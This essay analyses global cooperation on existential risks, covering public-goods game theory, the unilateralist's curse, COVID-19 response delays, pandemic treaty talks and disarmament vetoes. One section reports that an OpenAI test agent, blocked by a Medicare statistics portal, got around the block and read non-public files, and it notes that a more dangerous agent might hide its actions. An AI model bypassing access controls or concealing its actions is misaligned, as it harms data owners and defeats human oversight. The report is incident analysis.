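| Weakest effort | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Eradicating polio | Defeats the whole effort |
| Mutual restraint | D = max(d₁, …, dₙ) | Not building a technology that could kill everyone | Exposes everyone to the danger |

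### Asteroids and emissions

One state with good enough rockets could deflect an asteroid by itself, and its own survival would be reason enough to pay for it. Barrett's chapter in *Cross-Cutting Issues* (International Task Force on Global Public Goods, 2006) gives another case, the polio vaccines, which Americans developed for their own use and the rest of the world now uses too. If a project costs more than it is worth to any one country, several can share the cost, as European governments did when they set up the CERN physics laboratory.

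Capable states may still wait for each other. Hirshleifer showed that people undersupply a public good by more than usual when only the best effort counts, because your effort is wasted whenever somebody else does more. They undersupply it by less when the weakest effort counts, because nobody can make up for what you leave out. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments that bore this out.

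Free riders are therefore a bigger threat to asteroid defence than hold-outs are. An outsider could stop a mission only by attacking it. *Who shapes global risk?*, a forum essay by FJehn (2026), cites research by Kallenborn and Ackerman which suggests that terrorists might be able to do that.

The harm a hold-out does by refusing to cut emissions depends on its size. Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter, as Jonathan Anomaly (2009) notes in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*. The United States, the European Union and China account for more than half of all emissions to date, according to FJehn, and six countries hold 80 per cent of fossil fuel reserves. A few large members could make most of the cuts, but if one of them refused, a large share of emissions would continue.

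An outsider can also do harm beyond its own emissions, because some of the members' factories may move there. If members cut 100 tonnes and outsiders emit 20 more as a result, global emissions fall by only 80 tonnes. They still fall unless the outsiders' increase cancels the whole cut.

The Global Priorities Project considers the most likely levels of warming very unlikely to cause human extinction. It cites an estimate that medium-high emissions carry about a 10 per cent chance of 6°C of eventual warming and a 3 per cent chance of 10°C, though both figures are highly uncertain. Each hold-out state makes those extremes somewhat more likely, but a single modest emitter could be decisive only if the climate were very close to a tipping point.

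### The last country with polio

Eradication looks like the worst case for hold-outs, because a disease that survives in one country can spread again to all the others, but the incentives can still be good. According to Barrett's Task Force chapter, international help for eradicating smallpox came to about $100 million, and eradication then saved the industrial countries about $350 million a year. At that rate the help paid for itself in under four months.

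The last infected country has a strong reason to eliminate the disease, because it can then stop vaccinating permanently. Barrett calls this a coordination game if each country wants to eliminate the disease once all the others have done so. If the last country would still rather not pay for elimination, even though it would be better off with the disease gone everywhere, the game is a prisoners' dilemma. In a prisoners' dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

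Barrett concludes that coordination should have been enough to eradicate smallpox, but the campaign nearly failed. Some poor countries couldn't afford their part, and Barrett calls the voluntary contributions from abroad "miserly". The Task Force's preface adds that eradication may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's civil war. A weak link like this needs money or peace, and threats would not help. Anomaly reports that Barrett concludes more broadly that stable states may themselves be a global public good, since failed ones can undo everyone else's efforts.

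Barrett puts defence against bioterrorism in the same category, because a pathogen released anywhere endangers everyone. *The Corona-Pandemic*, a game-theoretic paper on COVID-19, makes the same point about natural outbreaks. Barrett expects governments to spend too little on preventing an attack and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. A stockpile makes a country less dependent on the weakest link, but only if the vaccine works against the pathogen released.

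### When staying out pays

Unlike the last country with smallpox, which gains by joining the eradication effort, the last country outside a ban on a useful technology may gain by staying out. In Barrett's example, a complete ban on the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer might leave every country better off, yet each would most like to be the only one still using them. A small outsider does little harm to the ozone layer because the damage adds up across countries, but even a small outsider might be too dangerous if the technology could kill everyone.

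Suppose that building such a technology brings 8 units of benefit to the country that builds it, and the danger does 5 units of harm to each of twenty countries, including the builder. A country that builds it alone gains 3 overall, while the other nineteen lose 95 between them. If that country thought the danger would do it 10 units of harm, it would choose not to build the technology even without a treaty. So a hold-out may simply be less worried than its neighbours, and they would find it hard to tell this from greed.

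Anomaly has a related objection to *Why Cooperate?*. Barrett treats global bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as public goods, but many people have no opinion on these technologies, or want them. Anomaly thinks the public good framework appeals because it deals with outcomes everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral views. Everyone would recognise survival as beneficial, but a government that regards extinction by AI as a fantasy will see a ban on advanced AI as a sacrifice with no benefit, and calling the ban a public good won't persuade it.

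Nuclear weapons do not fit into a single row of the table. The United States and Russia hold almost 90 per cent of them, and the Global Priorities Project says only those two could fight a 4,000-weapon war, which might threaten human survival. A small nuclear state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could cause a catastrophe on that scale only by starting a war that drew in the United States and Russia.

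### The most optimistic state decides

Solar geoengineering would cool the earth by reflecting sunlight back into space, most likely with particles released into the stratosphere. The Global Priorities Project calls it the only known way to lower temperatures quickly and cheaply, and warns that a country could start it alone. A single state could also deflect an asteroid, but with geoengineering the other states may not want it done. They might try to reverse the cooling, or blame it for their droughts.

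If a thick veil of particles failed and nobody restored it within a few months, temperatures would rise very fast. The Global Priorities Project thinks this is the direct effect that could plausibly be existential. The danger is smaller if many countries know how to maintain the veil, but any country that could maintain it could also start one.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that when several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, the step happens too often, even if all of them want only the common good. Each actor honestly estimates whether the step would help, and the one with the most favourable estimate decides whether it happens.

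The mathematics is in an earlier working paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013). Let V be the true value of the step. Each of N actors estimates V with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the step is in fact harmful, and each actor has a probability p of wrongly thinking it good, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

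Suppose errors follow the normal bell curve and the step is harmful by one standard deviation (the size of a typical error). Then p is about 16 per cent, and with four actors P is about 50 per cent. In the working paper's example, twenty nations are able to release cooling particles. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one would wrongly do so is 97 per cent, even if none of them is biased or selfish.

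Requiring three of five states to agree before acting would cut the chance of a mistaken launch to 3 per cent, from 58 per cent if any one of them may act alone. This argument for a common institution doesn't depend on free riding.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that the problem also arises in reverse, when any one actor can block a step that needs everyone, so it is not an argument for unanimity. Their example is the Norse god Baldr, who could leave the underworld only if every creature and object wept for him, and who stayed because one giantess refused. If twenty states must all ratify a good treaty, the most pessimistic state decides the outcome. If each has a 16 per cent chance of misjudging the treaty, the chance that at least one refuses is again 97 per cent.

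Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position would be less willing to act, or to block, on their own judgment. They could share their evidence, defer to an existing law or institution, or set a higher bar for themselves. In one version of the model, a state should act whenever it expects any benefit if no other state is able to act. If three others could act too, it should act only if the benefit it estimates is at least as large as a typical error in its estimate.

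*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that acting without general consent has mostly been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity. This is a reasonable objection to conformity as a general rule, but it carries less weight for existential risk, because every unilateral act on record left people alive to judge the result. Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking they would do little harm. They went on to destroy large areas of farmland, but Australians could at least try to control them.

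### Ten outsiders or three

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much danger a group of outsiders adds over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each state outside an agreement has a 1 per cent chance every year of causing an existential catastrophe. One outsider gets through twenty years without causing one with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is about 18 per cent. It rises to about 45 per cent with three outsiders and about 87 per cent with ten.

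Nobody has measured the 1 per cent, but the calculation shows how much each new member lowers the risk. Bringing in one of ten outsiders lowers it from 87 to 84 per cent, whereas bringing in the only one left lowers it from 18 per cent to zero. Because the last hold-out's signature lowers the risk about six times as much as the first one's, a shrewd government might wait to be last.

All this assumes independence, meaning that what happens in one country or year doesn't change the odds in any other, which is unlikely to be true. In the extreme case, a common cause, such as the same flawed safety test, would make all ten fail in the same year or not at all. Ten outsiders would then be no more dangerous than one, and the risk over twenty years would be 18 per cent.

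A subtler kind of dependence comes from doubt about the technology itself. Perhaps there is an even chance that it is harmless, and an even chance that each outsider adds 2 per cent a year. The average is still 1 per cent, but the results are quite different:

| Number of outsiders | Risk over 20 years if each independently adds 1% a year | Risk over 20 years if all add nothing or all add 2% a year, with equal chances |
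|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 17% |
| 3 | 45% | 35% |
| 10 | 87% | 49% |

Cutting the number of outsiders from ten to three lowers the risk by about 41 percentage points in the middle column but only 14 in the last, where the technology is so dangerous that even three are probably too many. If the technology is harmless, the number of outsiders makes no difference. People who disagree about how much hold-outs matter may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the technology is.

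The calculation also assumes that members are perfectly safe. A hundred members that each had a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of secretly causing the same disaster would together be as dangerous as the ten outsiders. If outsiders race each other, each may take more risks than it would alone, which would push its yearly risk above 1 per cent.

Treating all outsiders as equally dangerous may be the least realistic assumption. FJehn describes a model by Sandberg and Nelson in which anyone who wants to cause a global biological disaster must complete a series of difficult steps. If there are ten steps, a well-equipped group with an 80 per cent chance at each one succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. A poorly equipped group with a 30 per cent chance at each step succeeds about six times in a million, so some 18,000 such groups would be as dangerous as the well-equipped one. If better technology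 raised the poorly equipped group's chance at each step to 60 per cent, about 18 groups would be enough. Today the danger comes mainly from a few powerful institutions, but that could change quickly.

### How many could build the most advanced AI

So far, few actors can build powerful AI. FJehn wrote in March 2026 that very few companies build powerful new models because the work takes so much electricity and computing power, and named OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek as the biggest. Google belongs on that list too, but including it still leaves only two countries, with four American companies and one Chinese company.

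Counting states can therefore understate the danger. If each company independently carried the hypothetical 1 per cent yearly risk, a single hold-out state with three such companies would be as dangerous as three states with one each. But one government could regulate all three, and persuading the US and Chinese governments would cover every company on the list.

The evidence on how far everyone else lags is much weaker. It consists mainly of MIRI's rough 2025 estimates and Mahmood's unsourced figure for China, and neither establishes how fast a follower would advance with nobody left to copy.

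As training gets cheaper, leading companies can spend the savings on training larger models, so the group at the front may stay small. But if AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, and the computing needed to reach that level keeps falling threefold a year, as in the estimate that MIRI cites, more developers will be able to reach it every year, whatever the leaders do.

That growth matters more than the number of outsiders at the start. If three outsiders could build a dangerous system now and their number doubled every five years, the risk over twenty years would be about 90 per cent on the earlier assumptions, compared with 45 per cent if the number stayed at three. An agreement between a few states could therefore work well at first and become steadily less adequate. The threefold fall need not continue at the same rate, however. Much of it presumably comes from research at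 the leading companies, so a halt that covered their research might slow it.

Finished models can also spread without anyone repeating the training. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with enough chips can run and adapt the model. Far more people could then misuse a dangerous model than could build one.

The case that a few states are enough would be much stronger if, over several years, no company outside the United States and China came within a year or so of the leaders. It would also help if followers fell further behind whenever leading companies kept their methods and models secret, because the lag would then probably grow during a halt, when followers would have less to copy. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability would also have to fall slowly enough for the founders to recruit each newly capable state before it reached that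 level.

That case would be much weaker if even one company in a third country matched the leaders with a modest number of chips and its own methods. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would then delay the risk at best.

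## Does the lack of global institutions slow the response?

If the number of states and companies able to build a dangerous technology doubles every few years, a slow reaction can turn a problem that two governments could settle into one that involves twenty. COVID-19 is the best-documented test of Ord's claim that the lack of effective global institutions slows the world's reaction, although the pandemic came nowhere near threatening human survival. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), written for the UN's disaster risk office, puts the pandemic's death toll at 6 to 20 million, or around 0.1 per cent of the world's population. It concludes that existing arrangements suit events of known frequency and manageable severity, and are not fit for dangers that grow exponentially and reach every country.

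Responding to an existential risk takes five steps. Someone has to notice the danger (detection) and tell the people it threatens (notification). Governments have to agree on how serious it is (shared judgement), somebody needs the power to respond (authority to act), and people have to carry out the response (action). A global institution might speed up some of these steps and make no difference to others.

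### From Wuhan to a declared pandemic

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, gives enough dates to time each step of the response. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up the panel at its members' request.

| Step | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Wuhan doctors send a puzzling sample to a laboratory on 24 December 2019, and the WHO learns of the outbreak on 31 December | 7 days |
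| Notification | The WHO alerts every government on 5 January 2020 | 5 days |
| Shared judgement | China confirms on 20 January that the virus spreads between people, and the WHO's expert committee agrees on 30 January that this is an emergency | 25 days |
| Authority to act | The WHO's director-general declares an emergency on 30 January | Same day |
| Action | Many governments take concerted measures only after the WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March | About 6 weeks |

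The first two steps went fairly quickly. The WHO heard about the outbreak in three ways on the same day, none of them a formal report from the Chinese government. Taiwan's disease control agency emailed to ask about news reports, an online monitoring network picked up a translated Chinese news story, and the WHO's office in China saw a public bulletin from Wuhan's health commission.

It took much longer to agree on what the reports meant. The WHO told governments that the virus might spread between people, but it based its advice on the inconclusive evidence available at the time. The Panel thinks it should have told countries to assume human transmission as a precaution. After China confirmed human transmission, the WHO's committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring a "public health emergency of international concern", the WHO's highest level of alert.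 It recommended the declaration a week later, when 18 countries outside China had 98 cases between them. The Panel believes the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, so the disagreement delayed the declaration by about eight days.

Some of this slowness was deliberate. A global institution, the World Health Organization, already existed, but its members had written rules that made it cautious. The International Health Regulations of 2005 forbid unnecessary interference with travel and trade and set conditions that the director-general must meet before declaring an emergency. The Panel concludes that the regulations "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action".

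### What more authority might have saved

The WHO asked China to verify the reports on 3 January. It reached an agreement to visit Wuhan on 15 January, and its first team arrived on 20 January, the day China announced that the virus was spreading between people. This is the clearest case of delay from missing authority, because the WHO could not visit without China's agreement. The Panel wanted the WHO to be able to send investigators swiftly and publish their full findings at once, according to Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). A government could still turn investigators away, but it would be breaking a rule rather than declining a request, and the refusal would be a warning to everyone else.

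*Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much difference those weeks made, using a simulation of 340 Chinese cities. The simulation tracked how many people in each city were susceptible, exposed, infectious or no longer infectious each day, and used phone location data to determine how many travelled between cities. Once it roughly reproduced the real outbreak, Lai and colleagues ran it again with the same travel restrictions, isolation of patients and social distancing starting earlier or later.

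| When China acted | Cases compared with the real timing (middle half of simulations) | Approximate cases by 29 February | Cities affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks earlier | 95% fewer (93–97%) | 6,000 | 61 |
| 2 weeks earlier | 86% fewer (81–90%) | 16,000 | 130 |
| 1 week earlier | 66% fewer (50–82%) | 39,000 | 192 |
| Real timing | – | 114,000 | 308 |
| 1 week later | 3 times as many (2–4) | 340,000 | – |
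| 2 weeks later | 7 times as many (5–10) | 800,000 | – |
| 3 weeks later | 18 times as many (11–26) | 2 million | – |

The number of cases grew two- to threefold each week. On these figures, China would have had about 16,000 cases instead of 114,000 if it had acted two weeks sooner. A stronger WHO might have made this possible by putting investigators in Wuhan two weeks sooner, but only if they had immediately found the virus spreading between people and China had then brought its response forward by the same two weeks. That would be a very large gain from one additional power, but the virus would still have been in 130 cities, from which travellers could have carried it abroad.

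The figures are also less certain than they look. Lai and colleagues relied on data about symptomatic patients from early in the Wuhan outbreak, so they may have missed many mild infections, and they could not rule out that the weather helped reduce cases. The Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium's *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, a review of the study, cautions that other countries may not be able to copy some of the Chinese measures. The simulation covers only China, so it does not show how much other governments would have gained by acting earlier.

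### The lost month

On 30 January 2020 the WHO gave every government its strongest warning. China had reported 170 deaths, and the emergency committee said that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated cases early, traced contacts and promoted social distancing. Most governments did little until March. The Panel calls February "a lost month" because governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and because waiting to see what happened seemed to have fewer drawbacks than acting.

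The lack of global institutions did not prevent countries from acting. A minority took comprehensive measures in time, a handful of them before their first confirmed case. The Panel studied 28 countries and found that those that recognised the threat early and reacted comprehensively fared much better than those that waited. China, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam all tried aggressively to contain the virus. Several Asian governments already had clear chains of command for an outbreak because of SARS, a related disease that spread to 29 countries, territories and areas in 2003. Countries' preparedness scores did not predict how well they coped; the United States had the highest overall score on one index.

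A defender of global authority could reasonably blame the lost month on the fact that nobody could make well-informed governments act. But this assumes that the authority would have chosen better than the governments did. The WHO's experts were split on 22 January, and when they later recommended declaring an emergency, they advised against travel restrictions. A WHO that could issue orders would presumably have followed their advice and told the slowest governments to start testing and tracing contacts in early February. That might have saved many lives, but the WHO might also have overruled governments that wanted to close their borders.

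Other delays came from a lack of supplies. In early February the WHO warned that masks and protective suits would take four to six months to arrive. By April, 75 countries had restricted exports of medical supplies and medicines. The Panel found that no international system had large enough stockpiles or could ensure that supplies reached the countries that needed them. Even a decisive government could not always protect its nurses in March. This is the public good problem from the start of the argument, and a global fund could have helped without giving orders to anyone.

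COVID-19 therefore partly supports Ord's claim. More authority might have saved up to two weeks in January, and a shared stockpile would have helped from February onwards, but the longest delay came from governments that didn't act even though they were free to. If a pathogen were so deadly that two weeks decided whether anyone survived, the time saved by more authority might matter more than all the other factors.

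### A treaty for the next pandemic

Governments have known about many of these weaknesses for years. Between the 2009 flu pandemic and COVID-19, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions issued 16 reports, and the Panel says governments never implemented most of their recommendations. SARS, by contrast, had prompted governments to quickly conclude a decade of talks on revising the health regulations.

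In December 2021 the WHO's members decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and adopted the text on 20 May 2025. By then they had postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), countries would rapidly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that others made from them. Indonesia wanted something similar when it withheld its bird flu samples.

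The annex is still unfinished. Negotiators held eight rounds of talks from July 2025 and a ninth in November 2026, and they plan three more in early 2027, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They have moved their deadline from May 2026 to May 2027. Deutschlandfunk's *WHO-Chef Tedros fordert Ratifizierung von Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reports that no country can ratify the agreement until negotiators finish the annex. The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to enter into force.

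Nobody seems to be obstructing the talks. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a calm September round in which delegates discussed how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential", which laboratories and databases should take part, and who an advisory group should report to. Some delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. In November the French co-chair, Anne-Claire Amprou, called the exchanges "remarkably constructive". She had just returned to the talks, according to *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026). The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, was less patient and told delegates that the real deadline was the next pandemic, "which could arrive at any time".

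The United States says its withdrawal from the WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in a partisan Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement. The United States also rejected amendments to the health regulations that other countries agreed in 2024, which add a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". The American departure takes money and expertise away from the WHO, but it does not explain the delay by itself, because negotiators missed the 2024 deadline while the United States was still taking part.

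Even a finished agreement would have changed only some of what went wrong in 2020. A Wuhan laboratory had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but the sequence did not become public until 11 January. A duty to share it immediately could have saved up to nine days. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would also give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, tests and treatments they produce in a pandemic emergency, which would help countries that run short. But the agreement rules out any WHO power to impose lockdowns or vaccination, so governments could still delay acting, as they did in February 2020.

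### Chernobyl and an asteroid

Governments can agree much faster than this. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, a special session of the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. It obliges a state to report an accident that could spread harmful radiation to another country, including its time, place and type. The state must tell the IAEA and the affected countries, which it can tell directly or through the IAEA.

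The convention needed three states to bring it into force. According to the IAEA, three accepted it on the day it opened for signature, and it took effect thirty days later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties today. The convention was quick to negotiate partly because it requires little of its members. It sets no rules for running reactors and gives no one the right to inspect them, and each government gains more from being warned about its neighbours' accidents than it loses by reporting its own. This fits Cihon and colleagues' finding that more powerful bodies usually take longer to set up. The convention covers only notification, so it can help neighbours prepare for fallout but cannot prevent an accident.

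The International Asteroid Warning Network shows how to speed up shared judgement. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was between 40 and 90 metres across, big enough to destroy a city, and early calculations gave it a small chance of hitting the earth in December 2032. The network issued a formal warning on 29 January 2025, when that chance had passed 1 per cent. NASA's estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and fell almost to zero within a week as astronomers measured the orbit more precisely.

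The network had agreed on the 1 per cent threshold in advance, so it did not need a committee to decide whether the danger was serious enough. Under the health regulations, the test is instead whether an outbreak meets at least two of four conditions, such as being "unusual or unexpected", and experts can reasonably disagree about that. Asteroids are an easier case because their orbits obey known laws, observatories around the world can check the same object, and no government loses trade by reporting one. The asteroid also turned out to be harmless, so nobody had to decide who would pay for a mission to deflect it or who would have the authority to launch one, and the fast warning is weak evidence of how quickly those later steps would happen.

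### Three months to announce an AI breach

AI has no counterpart to the Chernobyl convention, and an incident in Australia gives some idea of what happens without one. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal AI agent that OpenAI was testing, without the usual safeguards of its public models, tried to find figures on public medical spending. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, blocked its access to some of the data, the agent got around the block and read non-public files.

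Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents laid before the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. On 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email, and the government told the public on 24 September.

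The announcement came 97 days after the breach. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, another 29 before it told anyone in the Australian government, and the last 14 within that government. OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

More than half the delay was therefore due to the failure to detect the breach. The government's own systems also missed it, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would ask why (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*). A duty to notify within a day or two would have removed about four weeks of the delay but not the first 54 days. Shortening that period would require someone to make developers monitor their agents while they run. A national regulator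 could do that for companies in its own country. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that governments should first consider enforcing existing laws against breaking into computers.

An international rule would help most when the company has to notify a foreign government. The health regulations and the nuclear convention both make states responsible for reporting, but here an American company had to work out for itself whom to tell in Canberra, and it chose a public mailbox. A list of official contacts would be easy to maintain and would not require any country to slow its AI development.

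The harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal held aggregated statistics rather than patients' records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Officials might well have moved faster if the agent had shut down a hospital. But a more dangerous agent might also try to hide what it had done, which could delay detection even longer.

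### A channel between Washington and Beijing

After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China said they had agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, and to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one says "super intelligence" and the Chinese one says "AI". Both governments also promised in these statements to improve crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal agreement on AI, and their full title says that the two capitals "need a habit of talking" before a crisis comes.

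In mid-November the channel was not yet operational. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the two sides would use their meetings in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share methods for testing advanced AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for an hour on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism, whose scope and operation remained unclear. This is weaker than the September statements, in which they had agreed to establish one. China's account of the meeting called for closer coordination on AI safety and for keeping AI under human control.

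The next day, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation unless a human is involved in the decision, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting includes this. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how it would be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The presidents may share a judgement about military AI, but they have not created any authority to act on it.

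Mistrust is a more likely cause of the slow start than the number of parties, since only two governments have to agree. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its controls on Chinese access to American chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. A government that reports an AI accident also reveals to its rival something about its laboratories' capabilities and weaknesses. A working channel would mainly speed up notification between these two countries, so Australia would not have learned of the Medicare breach any sooner.

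### Treaties measured in doublings

Delay may do more harm in AI than in other fields because the technology changes while governments talk. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that the length of tasks AI systems can complete doubles about every four months. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

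If something doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power t/4 in t months. That gives the following results for the agreements described above:

| Negotiation | Length | Growth in task length at a four-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification convention, from Chernobyl to entry into force | 6 months | About 3-fold |
| Pandemic Agreement, from the decision to negotiate to adoption | 41 months | More than 1,000-fold |
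| Pandemic Agreement, from the same decision to the annex's new deadline | 65 months | Nearly 80,000-fold |

At the start of a 41-month negotiation like the Pandemic Agreement's, AI systems might manage tasks that take a person an hour. By the time governments adopted the text, AI systems would manage tasks that take six months of full-time work. These figures are not forecasts, since the trend may slow and METR, which devised the measure, considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks. Longer tasks also don't translate directly into greater danger. But even if the doubling time were a year, task length would grow about tenfold during the negotiation, and AI systems would be quite different by the end from those that existed when talks began.

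This makes it risky to wait until a danger is obvious before starting to negotiate, as Bostrom warned. It also favours treaties like MIRI's draft and the Montreal Protocol, which allow a standing body to tighten limits quickly without reopening the whole agreement.

Shorter delays matter too. If the length of task that AI systems could complete was doubling every four months, it grew by about three-quarters in the 97 days between the Medicare breach and its public announcement.

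## How hold-outs have blocked, weakened or left agreements

The pandemic negotiations are slow, but negotiations on a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for nuclear weapons have not even started. Governments have discussed such a treaty since the 1990s without drafting one, because a few states, and for years a single state, have refused to let the talks begin.

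Governments can also negotiate a treaty and then decline to ratify it, reject the terms, withhold something the others need, or stay outside the treaty and do what its members have given up. The damage varies widely.

### One objection among sixty-five

The proposed fissile material cut-off treaty, which would ban the production of material for nuclear bombs, is meant to be negotiated at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The conference's 65 members work by consensus and must all agree even on its yearly programme of work, so any member can stop a negotiation before it starts.

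The Conference began work on the treaty in the late summer of 1998 but let it lapse the following January, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2000, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty urged the Conference to start at once and finish within five years, in a text quoted by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Disarmament Diplomacy explains that the United States was a major obstacle from 2004 because the Bush administration held that such a treaty could not be verified.

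On 29 May 2009 the Conference adopted its first programme of work in ten years. Nobody objected, Reaching Critical Will's *CD adopts a programme of work* reports. But the members also needed consensus on the practical arrangements, and by August they still did not have it. Japan's delegate said the Conference could not carry out its own consensus decision, according to a meeting summary by UN Geneva (2009).

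Pakistan was by now the objector. UN Geneva's *Secretary-General of the Conference Urges All Countries to Show Flexibility* (2010) summarises a February 2010 debate in which Pakistan's ambassador, Zamir Akram, explained why. He said the treaty would ban only future production, so it would make India's larger stockpile a permanent advantage. He added that other countries had agreed to sell India nuclear fuel for civilian use, which would free India's own uranium for weapons. Germany's ambassador replied that Pakistan could raise all this in the negotiations. Akram said he would not enter them without knowing what they were meant to achieve.

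The German reply has some force because Pakistan could always refuse to sign the finished treaty, but refusing a text that sixty other governments have accepted is much more embarrassing than refusing to begin negotiations. A state that expects to reject the result therefore does better to object early.

Zughni's *Pakistan Blocks CD Agenda Again* reports that Pakistan blocked the programme again in March 2012, although the proposal would only have set up a working group to explore elements of a treaty. Its position had not changed by 2025, when it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that a treaty that leaves existing stocks alone was a "non-starter". It also accused the treaty's main supporters of wanting a ban that would require no sacrifice from them, while blocking talks on nuclear disarmament and on weapons in space.

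This accusation has some merit. The Conference's 2024 decision, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026), refers to a "longstanding impasse" over starting negotiations on any item of its agenda. Pakistan's veto explains why one treaty is missing, but not why the Conference has produced no others.

The veto also applies only inside the Conference, so willing states could meet elsewhere and agree to stop producing bomb material. Akram called that idea an empty initiative. He was right about South Asia, because Pakistan would have kept producing the material.

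### Who was hiding behind Russia?

The consensus rule has also hindered talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. The convention's expert group dates from 2014. In 2021 Russia, the United States and others blocked the group from getting a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021). UN Secretary-General António Guterres then set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

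A week-long conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026, after an all-night session. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules.

Most accounts blame Russia for the failure of the UN talks on "killer robots". Russia challenged the presence of outside observers and then demanded a series of changes to the final document, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. On the last full day, an unnamed diplomat said that only one delegation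 still actively opposed opening negotiations.

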